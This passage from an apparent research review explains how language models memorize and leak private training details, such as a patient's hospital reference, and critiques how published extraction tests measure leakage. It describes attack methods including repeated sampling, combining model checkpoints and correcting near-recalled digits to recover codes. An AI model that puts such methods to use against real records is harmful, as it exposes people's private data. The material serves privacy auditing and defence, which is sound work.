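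A feed-forward layer works on one token's vector at a time. In 2021 Mor Geva and others proposed that it acts as a store of keys and values. It consists of many units called neurons, and its output is

m = Σ σ(kⱼ · h) vⱼ, summed over the neurons j.

Here h is the token's vector after attention, kⱼ is a neuron's key and vⱼ is its value. The function σ is close to zero when h and kⱼ match poorly. If a neuron's key matches the vector for "Tessa Varndell", the neuron adds its value, which might make "asthma" more likely. In a real network, one association may involve many neurons.

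After the last layer, the final token's vector determines the model's score for every possible next token.

### How a model recalls a famous fact

In the leading account of recall, attention gathers the words that identify the subject, feed-forward layers add information associated with those words, and later layers raise the probability of the answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues worked out these steps in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). For each model, they used about 1,200 facts that it completed correctly, for example by adding "Apple" after "Beats Music is owned by".

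1. Early feed-forward layers add information to the last token of the subject, here "Music". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 words that this token's vector most strongly promoted came from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at this token reduced that share by about 88%. Switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.
2. Information about the relation, "is owned by", reaches the last token of the prompt. Blocking this step cut the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%.
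3. In later layers, attention heads at the last token read from the subject and pick out the answer. Blocking this step cut the probability by up to 60%.

The heads in the third step help form the answer as well as pass it on. On average, the answer ranked about 1,000th in the subject's vector before a head moved it to first place. Attention put the final answer first in at least one layer for 68.2% of the facts, and feed-forward layers did so for 31.3%. In about 30% of the cases where attention picked out the answer in GPT-2, the researchers also found a head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer. Some associations may therefore be stored in attention heads as well as feed-forward layers.

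If a model recalled 6841 this way, early layers would build a vector for "Varndell" containing what the model associates with her. The words "hospital reference" would indicate what to look for, and later heads would raise the score of 6, then of 8, and so on. None of these experiments tested a number like this.

Newer models seem to settle on an answer at a similar stage. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital. After every layer, they converted the last token's vector into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the final one. In every model family, a clear gap between the stored capital and the false one opened only in the second half of the network.

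Where the association comes from varies more. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, used a method called causal tracing on 17 models. They scrambled the subject of a prompt, restored the original output of one part of the network, and calculated

effect = P(answer, part restored) − P(answer, nothing restored).

If restoring a layer raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.35, its effect is 0.30. In GPT and LLaMA models, early feed-forward layers had large effects. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers mattered more.

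A second test seemed to contradict this, because the effect barely fell when the researchers put the scrambled attention outputs back into the Qwen models. They concluded that this test didn't suppress attention enough, and a third test, which set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, again pointed to attention. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the apparent location of a fact can depend on the method, even within one model. The four models they describe most fully have only 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and the tracing used 100 facts per model.

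### When the model can copy instead

If the query contains the detail, the model can use attention heads to copy it. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) describes one kind, induction heads, which complete sequences that have already occurred in the text. If a letter contains TV-1203-6841 twice, an induction head can match the second "TV-1203-" to the first and raise the score of "6" as the next character.

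In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) made copying compete with recall by using prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. They measured how much each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4B, an open model, promoted "Warsaw" over "London". One head in layer 15 consistently promoted the stored answer. When they multiplied that head's output by −0.7, which reversed and slightly weakened it, the model gave the false capital in 88% of 62,992 prompts and the stored one in 4%.

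Making the model recall the stored answer was harder. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* reports that strengthening heads that favoured this answer never raised its share above 20% in this model, and hypothesises that such heads work by suppressing copying. Yu and colleagues also found that their "memory head" promotes geographic words in general, so it is unlikely to be where the model stores the link between Poland and Warsaw.

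A head may play a different role in another prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues cite work by Li and others in which heads switched between promoting the stored answer and the supplied one when the conflict changed slightly. The models' answers also change with the prompt. Larger models tended to give the stored answer more often, but rewording the question could change how often a model did so by 80 percentage points or more. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B but lowered it in some Qwen3 and Ministral models.

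Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, pushed three small models in both directions. They calculated a vector v by taking the model's average internal state when a false answer appears in an irrelevant sentence, and subtracting its average state when a sentence presents that answer as fact. They then added a multiple of v to the state h at a chosen token:

h′ = h + αv

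A positive α pushes the model towards recall and a negative α towards copying. An α of −3 was enough to induce copying when applied at the subject, the false answer or the end of the prompt. Inducing recall took an α of 30, worked only at the false answer, and made the model's text less fluent. At the best layer, it raised the share of correct stored answers in Gemma2-2B from almost zero to 66% on one set of questions. The model attended less to the false answer and more to the subject, and the stored answer then overtook the false one.

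The models could still recall these answers, but they gave the false answer in the prompt instead. This helps explain why replacing a detail can hide recall that would show if the detail were blanked out. However, the prompts told the models to copy an answer whenever the text contained one, so the experiment may exaggerate how much easier copying is than recall.

### Localizing long passages

Two studies from 2024 looked for memorized passages in older models. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) examined the 12-layer GPT-Neo 125M. Given the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 passages from its training data, the model produced the next 50 exactly for 442 of them.

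The researchers measured how strongly a small change in each weight would affect the model's loss on a passage. For memorized passages, the weights with the strongest effect lay more in the lower layers than they did for other passages. One low-layer attention head stood out because it attended mainly to rare words. Changing a single such word, "email", about 20 tokens before the continuation began, reduced the matching text by 45 tokens out of 50. They suggest that the model may use a passage's rare words to look up the rest. If so, the rare word "Varndell" would be a much better cue to the clinic letter than "clinic".

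Stoehr and colleagues then tried to remove the passages by changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. This worked at least as well as changing all the weights, but changing a random 0.1% didn't work.

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) found less clear-cut results in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They continued training pairs of Pythia models from the same starting point, adding new passages to the data of only one model in each pair. The other model, used as a control, could predict about a quarter of the memorized tokens without having seen the passages.

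The researchers excluded those tokens and transplanted internal states from the trained model into the control. A transplant at the last layer made the control produce the next memorized token 85% of the time, but no transplant at a single location reliably made it produce four memorized tokens in a row. In most layers, more than half of the successful transplants still worked when the control used its own attention or feed-forward weights for that layer. Transplants in a few low layers depended more on the trained model's weights, so those layers probably hold more of the detail specific to the passage.

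Huang and colleagues conclude that a model stores part of a passage and rebuilds the rest with its general knowledge of language. Such knowledge should help less with 6841, because the digits are random.

### Separating memorized text by curvature

More recent work has looked for a kind of weight change that memorized text depends on, rather than for a single location. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) used the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss bends upward as the weights move in a given direction, meaning a combined change to many weights.

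For a single memorized text, some directions are very sharp, because a small change along them ruins the model's prediction. But each memorized text depends on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for the Varndell letter and zero for 9,999 other letters. Its average curvature is 0.01. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of 1 for every letter, so its average is 1. Removing the directions with low average curvature should therefore damage memorized details more than general skills.

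To estimate the averages for a weight matrix, the researchers collected the inputs a to the matrix and the slopes g of the loss at its outputs. They approximated the curvature as

F ≈ E[ggᵀ] ⊗ E[aaᵀ],

where E is an average over many tokens and ⊗ combines the two matrices into one. This gives a list of directions ranked by curvature. In three layers of OLMo-2 7B, the researchers kept the top directions that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and removed the rest.

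Before the edit, the model reproduced 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages exactly, and afterwards 3.4%. For historical quotations, which the researchers had not used to choose the settings, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
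| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reproducing memorized text | 3–16% |

The second and third rows compare copying with recall. The model could still find an answer in a supplied text almost as well as before, but it had lost some of the facts stored in its weights. Accuracy fell most on rarer kinds of fact. It dropped by 78% relative to the original model for companies' chief executives, but hardly changed for some common kinds of fact. Private details are rarer still, so they may depend even more on low-curvature directions, although the study didn't test them.

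Arithmetic also depends on these directions, so they are not simply a store of memorized text. A standard way of simplifying weight matrices, which doesn't measure curvature, did about as well on this model, leaving it able to recite 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations. The results are better evidence that recitation depends on narrowly used parts of the weights than that curvature is needed to find them.

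### Confining memorization to chosen neurons

A developer can also try to decide in advance where a model will store memorized text. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first trained small models without such a plan, using children's stories and repeating 100 of them 128 times. They then tried to find and remove the neurons responsible for the repeated stories. In a second version, the repeated text also contained random tokens. The random text was easier to remove without harming the model. The natural stories seemed to share neurons with the model's general language ability.

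The researchers then trained a reserved set of neurons only on the repeated stories, and the rest only on other text. They now knew which neurons the repeated stories had changed, but removing those neurons still made the model worse on new stories. The two sets had been trained together, and the other neurons had come to depend on the reserved ones.

Their final method gives every document an identifier that switches on its own subset of the reserved neurons, while all documents still train the shared neurons. Other documents rarely use the same subset, so they are less likely to overwrite what it stores, and the shared neurons are less likely to depend on it. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, removing the reserved neurons after training closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The remaining gap means the shared neurons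 had also memorized something. Where a model stores text therefore depends partly on how its developer trains it.

### Does removing the output show where the detail was?

Changing some weights can stop the model from producing a detail even if those weights don't hold it, because the model may only need them to retrieve it. Suppose a low-layer head has to process "Varndell" before a feed-forward layer can supply 6841. Disabling the head would stop the model from producing the number, even though the link between the name and the number was intact. Another query might still retrieve the number without that head.

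Stoehr and colleagues' comparison with random weights shows that the choice of weights matters, but they chose the weights with the most influence on the output, which may not be the ones that hold the passage. Huang and colleagues tested this kind of edit, along with one that changes all the weights. With the original prompts, they could still recover 22% of the passages in full. The figure rose to 56% when they moved the start or end of the prompt or swapped in similar words, which shows that much of the text the edits had apparently removed was still in the model.

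The inference can also fail in the other direction. A 2023 study by Peter Hase and others, cited by Geva and colleagues, found that a stored fact can be changed by editing weights outside the location that localization methods identified. A successful edit may override a fact without changing the weights that originally supplied it.

A transplant into a control model is stronger evidence, because it tests whether a part of the network can supply the detail to a model that never learned it. But a transplanted internal state may only carry information that earlier weights produced. Researchers would have to transplant weights to find where the detail is stored.

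### From famous facts to private details

A model can store a detail as part of a word sequence or as an association with a person. If it has stored only the sequence, it may continue "Her hospital reference is TV-1203-" with 6841 when the query contains the rest of the letter, but fail when someone asks for Tessa Varndell's reference in other words. If it has stored the association, her name and a differently worded question could be enough for it to produce the number. Merullo and colleagues' edit affected the two kinds of storage differently, removing most memorized passages but leaving most facts.

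The work on capitals and companies concerns associations that probably appear many times in a model's training data, in many different sentences. A clinic letter has only one wording, so a model trained on it may well store something closer to a sequence. That would fit the sharp drop in recall when Pinto and colleagues reworded their questions about scanned pages. If so, the steps that Geva and colleagues found for famous facts may be a poor guide to how the model produces 6841.

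The passage studies have the opposite problem, because they look at much longer text that the model has usually seen many times. Huang and colleagues did run one test in which a model saw each passage only once. With batches of 128 examples, their largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, could then reproduce about 12 tokens in a row from an ordinary passage and about 5 from a passage with its words shuffled. Larger batches reduced the figure for ordinary passages. They conclude that a model of this size is extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary passage from one exposure in pretraining.

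That conclusion is less reassuring for short details. Tessa Varndell's reference has only four random digits, and fine-tuning usually repeats each letter. The test also took the longest match over many prompts, so the model may have been able to guess some of those tokens. The test can't show whether a model would store four particular digits after a single exposure, or which weights would hold them.

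## Which details are most at risk?

Repetition is the best-studied risk factor, and its effect is clearest when researchers control it. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) added 1 to 50 copies each of e-mail addresses and phone numbers to fine-tuning data. The input was the text before the detail and the target was the detail, so the models could not copy it from the input. Training went through the data three times, so a detail with 5 copies came up 15 times.

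Given the preceding text, Llama 3.2 1B produced 16.4% of the details that had 5 copies, 64.4% of those with 10 and 94.7% of those with 20. Gemma 2 2B produced 88.1% of those with 10 copies. Gemma 3 1B produced almost none of those with 10 copies and 61.7% of those with 50. The risk to a detail with 10 copies can therefore differ greatly between models of about the same size.

Each level of repetition used different details, so the researchers also trained Gemma 2 on the same 50 details at several levels. It produced none of them after one copy of each, 36% after 5 copies, 90% after 10 and 98% after 50. Because it produced none after one copy, guessing probably contributed little to the later successes.

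Repeated passes through the data have a similar effect. Roth found that memorization kept rising after the pass with the best validation loss and levelled off only after roughly ten times as many passes.

### Why two studies disagree about repetition

Lukas and colleagues found that leakage was proportional to repetition. Szep and colleagues, who measured something different, called frequency a poor predictor.

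Lukas and colleagues generated text from GPT-2 without a prompt, grouped the personal identifiers by how often they occurred in the training data, and calculated how often the model produced those in each group. Identifiers that occurred twice as often leaked about twice as often on average. Szep and colleagues instead plotted each name's count in the discharge summaries against the number of times Llama 3.2 1B produced it. A straight line through the points explained 23.7% of the variance.

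Both results can hold in the same data. Suppose four names occur 10 times each, and a model produces them 0, 0, 0 and 8 times. Four other names occur 20 times each, and the model produces them 0, 0, 0 and 16 times. The group averages, 2 and 4, are exactly proportional to frequency. But frequency explains only about 3% of the variance among the eight names, because it doesn't predict which name in each group will leak.

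Szep and colleagues' count also includes many guesses. It comes from the enhanced prefix test, which supplies a name's first letter and counts any name from the dataset, not just the correct one. The base model produced 9,638 such names before fine-tuning, compared with 11,754 after. The plot comes from a single training run, and the names appeared only in the inputs, which the model may not have had to predict. It is therefore weak evidence against an effect of repetition. The researchers also found that the model memorized names in document headers, which were among the most frequent, only when the learning rate was about ten times higher. Where a name appears may therefore matter as well as how often.

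The relationship between repetition and leakage need not be a straight line. In Noor and colleagues' test, doubling the copies from 5 to 10 almost quadrupled Llama's success rate. Lukas and colleagues contrast their result with work by Kandpal and others, in which leakage of whole passages rose more than proportionally with repetition.

The size of the training set also matters. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, planted the same text in training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. For the same number of copies, models pretrained on the larger set memorized the text less on nearly every test. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, suggest why models need many copies of some text to remember it. In Pythia models, training on other text tended to undo the memorization of duplicated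 passages, so the models needed further copies to retain them. This happened less with rare passages.

### Timing and the learning rate

In its simplest form, a training step changes a weight w by

Δw = −η × ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss and η is the learning rate. If η stays constant, a detail that appears late has an advantage, because fewer later steps can overwrite it. But developers often lower η as training goes on, so late examples also change the weights less.

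Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both cases in the bank experiment, where the codes were missing from the inputs. Each code appeared eight times within one part of training. The table gives median exposure at the end of training.

| When the code appeared | Constant learning rate | Decaying learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

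The constant rate was 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, while the decaying rate started at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and followed a cosine curve. If that curve falls to zero, its average is about 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ in the first fifth, 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ in the middle and 0.16 × 10⁻⁶ in the last. The two schedules therefore have the same average rate in the middle fifth, where the exposures are also close. In the last fifth, the decaying rate averages about a sixteenth of the constant one.

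The schedules differed in both peak learning rate and shape, so this comparison can't show how much the shape alone matters. Under the decaying rate, one of the three runs had its highest median for codes from the middle of training, not the start.

The screenshot experiment was better controlled, because both learning rate schedules had the same peak. Each code appeared only twice. Showing the codes later in training raised their exposure under the constant rate and lowered it under the decaying one, in all four models and every run. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B under the decaying rate, codes that appeared 125 training steps apart had higher exposure than codes that appeared 16 steps apart. This may be because the wider gap put the first appearance earlier, when the learning rate was higher.

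Wei and colleagues found that models didn't retain text inserted only in the first quarter of pretraining. Models memorized more of the text when it was inserted only in the last quarter than when it was spread throughout. They recommend putting sensitive data early, but in the bank experiment that would have been the worst choice under the decaying learning rate. One difference between the experiments is the amount of later training. Wei and colleagues' models processed another 75 billion tokens after the first quarter, while the bank model saw about 8,000 more short examples after the first fifth.

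### The effect of other records

Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the other codes in the training data. When every code appeared four times, the median exposure was 3.36, or a rank of about 970 out of 10,000. When the data also included codes that appeared more often, the median exposure for the codes that appeared four times was 13.29, so at least half of them ranked first.

This doesn't prove that one code helped the model to store another, because the mixed training data also contained far more planted examples. One version of the experiment had 1,856 planted examples among 10,003 training examples, compared with 256 planted examples when every code appeared four times. The model may simply have had more training in producing codes that weren't in the query.

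A second experiment kept the total fixed and changed only the order. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 64 codes that each appeared eight times, the last time about 95% of the way through training. They added 64 companion codes that also appeared eight times each, the last time at either 90% or 99%. Ending the companions at 90% instead of 99% raised exposure for 86% of the original codes, with a median increase of 4.77 bits. Median exposure without companions was between the medians for those two conditions. Earlier companions might therefore help the model store the original codes, later ones might interfere with storing them, or both effects might occur.

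In a single run, seeing the format more often did not raise exposure. The researchers replaced the repeated companions with 512 codes that appeared once each and filled the same number of training examples. Median exposure was 1.16, compared with 7.21 with the repeated companions and 1.91 with no companions.

Wei and colleagues found little interference between categories of text in pretraining. They planted book passages, personal information and exam questions together, then compared the results with those from models given only one category. Memorization within each category hardly changed. This suggests that a novel has little effect on whether a model memorizes a clinic letter, but it doesn't show whether other clinic letters have an effect.

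### Adding or removing other people's data

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) studied how one person's data affects another's. They inserted Enron e-mail addresses into Wikipedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on that text. They then prompted the model with 25,000 short pieces of unrelated web text and searched its output for the training addresses.

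The researchers trained ten models, starting with a tenth of the addresses and adding another tenth for each new model. With random sampling, the model trained on half the addresses produced 57 of them, and the one trained on all of them produced 283. Addresses present from the start also became easier to extract. The number of existing addresses that leaked rose by up to about 7.5 times, depending on the comparison.

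Part of this increase may have come from models writing addresses more often after training on more of them, which would give them more chances to produce a real one. If an attacker already has everything in someone's record except the address, the risk to that person might not rise by the same factor.

Removing addresses also exposed new ones. Borkar and colleagues deleted every address the model had produced, retrained it from the base model and repeated the queries. The new model produced addresses that the first had not. After four rounds of deletion and retraining, the model produced no more addresses in response to these queries. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

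Retraining can change a model's output by chance, so the researchers also retrained five times without deleting anything. In all five comparisons, the models trained after deletions revealed a larger number of distinct addresses than these controls. The newly exposed addresses had unusually low perplexity in the original model, which suggests they were already close to being extractable. A hospital that deletes one patient's letters and retrains could therefore make another patient's details easier to extract.

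### Details that appear later

A detail can also become extractable after the model has stopped training on it. Borkar and colleagues saved copies of their models throughout training and found addresses that a model didn't produce soon after training on them but did produce later. They call this assisted memorization, and in some settings it accounted for up to a third of the memorized addresses.

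An address usually emerged because the model had just trained on text that shared a name with it. The researchers found 177 cases, removed the overlapping text from the training just before each address emerged, and repeated that part of the training. Only 10 of the addresses still appeared.

Some of these cases may be guesses, because later text about people named John might make a model more likely to write an address beginning john.williams@ even if it had never seen that address. Ruling this out would require a control model trained on the later text but not on the address.

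*Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* reports a similar effect for complex passages that a model saw only once. Many didn't seem memorized at first, but the model could reproduce them later in training without seeing them again. Small random changes to the weights could also make the model reproduce such passages. Random changes contain no information about the passages, so this is good evidence that they were already stored in the weights.

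The finding complicates Huang and colleagues' conclusion about passages seen once in pretraining, because testing how much text a model can reproduce may miss passages that are stored but not yet extractable. A test based on the model's loss on a passage, proposed in the latent-memory study, can detect some of these.

### Model size, language and the preceding text

Larger models usually recall more. Lukas and colleagues tested whether models could recover masked names from the text on both sides. In e-mails, GPT-2 Small recovered 6.3% of the names, and GPT-2 XL, which is more than twelve times as large, recovered 15.3%. In the court cases, however, GPT-2 Large recovered 18.3% and GPT-2 XL only 13.1%. Wei and colleagues found that a model with 8 billion weights needed fewer copies of a text to memorize it than a model with 1 billion.

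*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) reports that models reproduced e-mail addresses much more often than phone numbers. Larger models reproduced more e-mail addresses exactly, but the paper found no such trend for phone numbers. Even within one planted biography, Wei and colleagues' models could memorize one fact and miss another.

Studies disagree about which languages leak the most training text. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned one model on invented financial documents in seven languages, and recovered more names from the English and Spanish documents than from the German, Italian and Swedish ones. The differences were typically 2 to 4 percentage points. Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, found the most leakage in Italian. When prompted with five words from medical texts, their Italian model reproduced over 8,000 different pieces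 of training text, while their English model reproduced fewer than 1,000. But they used a different base model for each language, so the gap may have little to do with language.

More preceding text usually helps a model recall the missing detail, up to a point. Szep and colleagues found that success rose sharply between 25 and 50 tokens and little after that. Some of this gain comes from better guessing, since longer excerpts sometimes helped the base model too. In Wei and colleagues' test with planted biographies, the 8-billion-weight model inferred missing details with nearly 100% accuracy after training on 16 copies, when the query included most of the other facts about the person. Accuracy was much lower when the query contained only the name.

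Varied wording can narrow that gap. At high levels of repetition, the model did better on the name-only test when the researchers trained it on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. Ten differently worded letters about Tessa Varndell might therefore make her details easier to get from her name alone than ten copies of one letter would.

### Can anyone certify a single record as safe?

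Suppose the hospital blanks out Tessa Varndell's reference and finds that the true digits rank 3,000th among the 10,000 candidates, an exposure of about 1.7 bits. That is good evidence that this version of the model won't reveal the digits in response to this query, but much weaker evidence about the next version. Adding new letters, deleting other patients' letters or changing the learning rate could raise the exposure of a record even if the record itself hasn't changed.

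Testing a planted canary is less informative than testing her actual letter because, even if both appear eight times, they may come up at different points in training and have different neighbours. Schwarzschild and colleagues advise auditors to report the learning-rate schedule and the placement and spacing of canaries, and to check whether their conclusions hold when these change.

General memorization scores don't reliably identify the individual records that will leak. Noor and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen extracted detail scores higher than one that wasn't extracted, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Across their four models, exposure gave 0.69, and a method designed to detect whether a record was in the training data gave only 0.54. In separate tests, that method had distinguished training records from new ones with a score above 0.96 for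 several models. Lukas and colleagues found little overlap between the identifiers that different GPT-2 models leaked, apart from the most repeated ones.

A certificate for Tessa Varndell's letter would therefore have to name the model version and the queries tested. The hospital would need to repeat the test after every update, including one that only deletes other patients' letters.

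## Do published tests overstate or understate leakage?

Published tests both overstate and understate leakage. They overstate it when they count guesses as recall, and understate it when they miss details that someone with more patience or a better query could get from the same model.

### Guesses that pass for recall

Luo and colleagues, who found the near-identical fax numbers, argue that most reported recoveries of personal identifiers are guesses from cues. They score the cue for an e-mail address by applying their overlap measure to each of its two parts and averaging the results by length:

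cue = (|u| × c(u) + |d| × c(d)) / (|u| + |d|)

Here u is the part of the email address before the @ sign, d is the domain without its ending, and |u| and |d| are their lengths. For each part, c is the length of the longest run of characters it shares with the query, divided by the length of the part. The comparison ignores capitalization, spaces and punctuation.

Suppose a query contains the words "Tessa Varndell of Carrow Glass" and the model has to supply her e-mail address. The cue depends on what her address really is:

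| True address | Overlap before the @ | Overlap in the domain | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| tessa.varndell@carrowglass.example | 13 of 13 | 11 of 11 | 1.00 |
| tvarndell@carrowglass.example | 8 of 9 | 11 of 11 | 0.95 |
| lighthouse77@carrowglass.example | 1 of 12 | 11 of 11 | 0.52 |
| lighthouse77@quillpost.example | 1 of 12 | 2 of 9 | 0.14 |

Many companies join an employee's first name and surname with a dot, so a model could easily write the first address without having seen it. A correct answer would therefore be weak evidence of recall. Getting the last address right would be strong evidence, because nobody could work it out from her name and employer.

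Luo and colleagues applied this measure to three multilingual models with 560 million to 13 billion weights. They took e-mail addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from mC4, the public web dataset on which the models had trained, and gave each model the 100 tokens before each address or number. The largest model correctly produced 527 e-mail addresses and 118 phone numbers. The average cue was 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Half of the correct phone numbers were French, because the French pages contained many near-duplicate numbers.

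The researchers then calculated the success rate only for details whose cue was below a threshold τ:

HR(τ) = P(correct | cue < τ)

With τ at 0.5, the rate was close to zero in every language.

Their strongest evidence comes from 16,826 examples whose e-mail addresses were not in the training data. When the cues were equally strong, the models succeeded at almost the same rate on these as on the training examples. If recall had contributed much, the models would have done better on the training examples.

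Queries built around a person's name gave similar results. Across six wordings, the largest model produced 172 correct e-mail addresses, of which 143 were Gmail addresses, mostly with the owner's name before the @ sign. It had also produced only three of the 172 from the original text. The few correct phone numbers were all Russian, and each query that produced one included an e-mail address containing the digits.

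### Limits of the cue test

The success rate without strong cues was very low but not zero. The largest model's correct answers included a Belarusian e-mail address with a cue of 0, an English phone number with a cue of 0.20 and a Swedish one with a cue of 0.33. These may be genuine recall, since the queries contained little or none of the answer.

The threshold can also exclude genuine recall. In the table above, nothing in the query suggests "lighthouse77", but the company's name raises the cue for the third address to 0.52. If a model recalled that address, a test with τ at 0.5 would exclude it. The measure can also miss cues, because it detects only shared characters. If a company called Norfolk Timber Repairs uses the domain ntr, a model could guess the domain from the initials, although the overlap is only one character in three.

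The evidence was also weaker in a second test, in which Luo and colleagues gave GPT-J, an English-language model with 6 billion weights, the text before e-mail addresses in the Enron messages. GPT-J produced 333 of the addresses, or 0.95%. The average cue was 0.77 for these addresses and 0.55 for the rest, a much smaller gap than in the multilingual test.

The study covers only pretraining, and the models had one attempt at each detail. It is good evidence that a typical contact detail on the web is hard to recall in a single attempt. It provides little evidence about clinic letters that a hospital has used for fine-tuning, where the model is trained on each letter several times.

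### The 13.6% figure

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* reports a much higher success rate, also from one attempt per detail. The researchers ran their detection software on the Pile, a large public training dataset, and checked 1,750 of the results by hand. This gave them 483 genuine identifiers. They then gave Pythia-6.9B, which had trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of the text before each one. The model reproduced 13.6% of the identifiers exactly. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages:

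| Type of identifier | Tested | Reproduced exactly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail addresses | 214 | 42 | 19.6% |
| IP addresses, which identify devices on a network | 127 | 18 | 14.2% |
| US and Canadian phone numbers | 61 | 2 | 3.3% |
| The same, with the country code | 81 | 4 | 4.9% |

The model often got part of an identifier right. It produced the part before the @ sign for 26.2% of the e-mail addresses and the domain for 30.8%. It produced the area code for 19.7% of the phone numbers without a country code. These parts can reveal someone's employer or region, but they are also the easiest to guess. For example, the model may be able to guess an area code from a city mentioned in a letter.

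The researchers used no control model and did not measure cues, so the 13.6% mixes recall with guessing. It also isn't an estimate for the whole Pile, because they sampled each type of identifier separately and spread the sample over five kinds of source, whereas the Pile contains roughly 40 times as many e-mail addresses as phone numbers. Weighting the results by identifier type alone would raise the figure to about 18%.

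Measured leakage seems to depend heavily on which details are tested. GPT-J is about the same size as Pythia-6.9B and was also trained on the Pile, but its success rate on Enron e-mail addresses was about a twentieth of Pythia's rate on addresses from across the dataset. The Pythia sample may contain more addresses that appear on many pages, such as an organisation's contact address. It is hard to say how much of the gap is due to repetition without knowing how often each address occurs.

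### Details that the model nearly recalls

Exposure can detect a detail that a model has only partly stored, but it needs a fixed list of candidates. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri propose a measure that works for any text. They give the model the correct text up to each position and count how many of the next n tokens are not its first choice. This count is the number of corrections the text needs.

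If the reference is again 6841, with one token per digit, the model's first choices might be 6, then 8, then 2 instead of 4. If its first choice after 684 is 1, then k is 1. Greedy decoding produces the wrong reference, so an exact-match test records no leak. But someone could change each digit of that output in turn and let the model continue from there. With four positions and nine alternatives for each, that would take at most 36 further guesses, compared with up to 10,000 without the model.

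Chen and Shokri tested the last 10 tokens of 7,000 texts from the Pile. For Pythia-6.9B, k was 0 for 10.5% of the texts, and 1 or 2 for nearly 19%. They call the 89.5% of texts with k above 0 partially memorized. That label is too broad, because it includes texts for which the model's first choice was wrong at all 10 positions, and because any competent model predicts many tokens of ordinary prose correctly without having seen the text. Comparing these values of k with those for texts outside the training data would show how much of the success comes from memorization.

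The researchers also tried to recover the texts that greedy decoding misses. Their method favours tokens that are much more probable under the target model than under a small reference model. On average across the seven datasets, it recovered 9.1% of the texts with k = 1 and 0.2% of those with k = 2. It also missed about an eighth of the texts that greedy decoding recovers, so on its own it would recover slightly fewer texts than greedy decoding. Although nearly recalled text is common, using both methods would raise the total only from 10.5% to a little over 11%.

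Accepting near-misses as successes can also overstate leakage. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi) found that the success rate for 500-token passages doubled when outputs 95% similar to the original were accepted. A passage with a few changed words may matter as much as an exact copy for copyright, but for privacy the few wrong tokens may be the only ones that matter. A model could reproduce a 500-token letter with only the four digits of the hospital reference wrong, and the output would be more than 99% correct without revealing the reference.

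### Many attempts at the same detail

Someone trying to get a detail from a model can change the query, sample repeatedly or try another version of the model. For this reason, More et al. count a text as extracted if any of several attempts produces it. They tested Pythia models of five sizes at different points in training, using prompts of different lengths.

Combining any two of these kinds of variation extracted two to three times as much text as the basic test, which used one model and one prompt length. Longer prompts worked better on average, but some texts could be extracted only with shorter prompts, and some only from smaller models. Leaving the largest model out of the combination hardly reduced the total amount of text extracted. Removing duplicates from the training data lowered the success rates, but combining attempts still raised them.

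The researchers also tested 2,000 personal identifiers from the Pile. The best single model and saved copy produced 22.2% of them. Combining model sizes raised this to 31.0%, and combining saved copies raised it to 33.1%. A test with one model would therefore have missed about a third of the identifiers that at least one saved copy produced.

These figures don't control for guessing, and the chance of a correct guess also rises with the number of attempts. Suppose a model that has never seen a patient's record has a 2% chance of naming the right city in each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of naming it at least once in 40 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Forty different guesses at a random four-digit code would succeed only 0.4% of the time. A fair comparison would give a control model the same number of attempts.

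More and colleagues also had the correct answers, so they could tell which attempt had succeeded. As with the lists of 50 cities, repeated attempts are most dangerous when a person can check the model's answers, for example by trying each code on a website.

### Adding other text to the query

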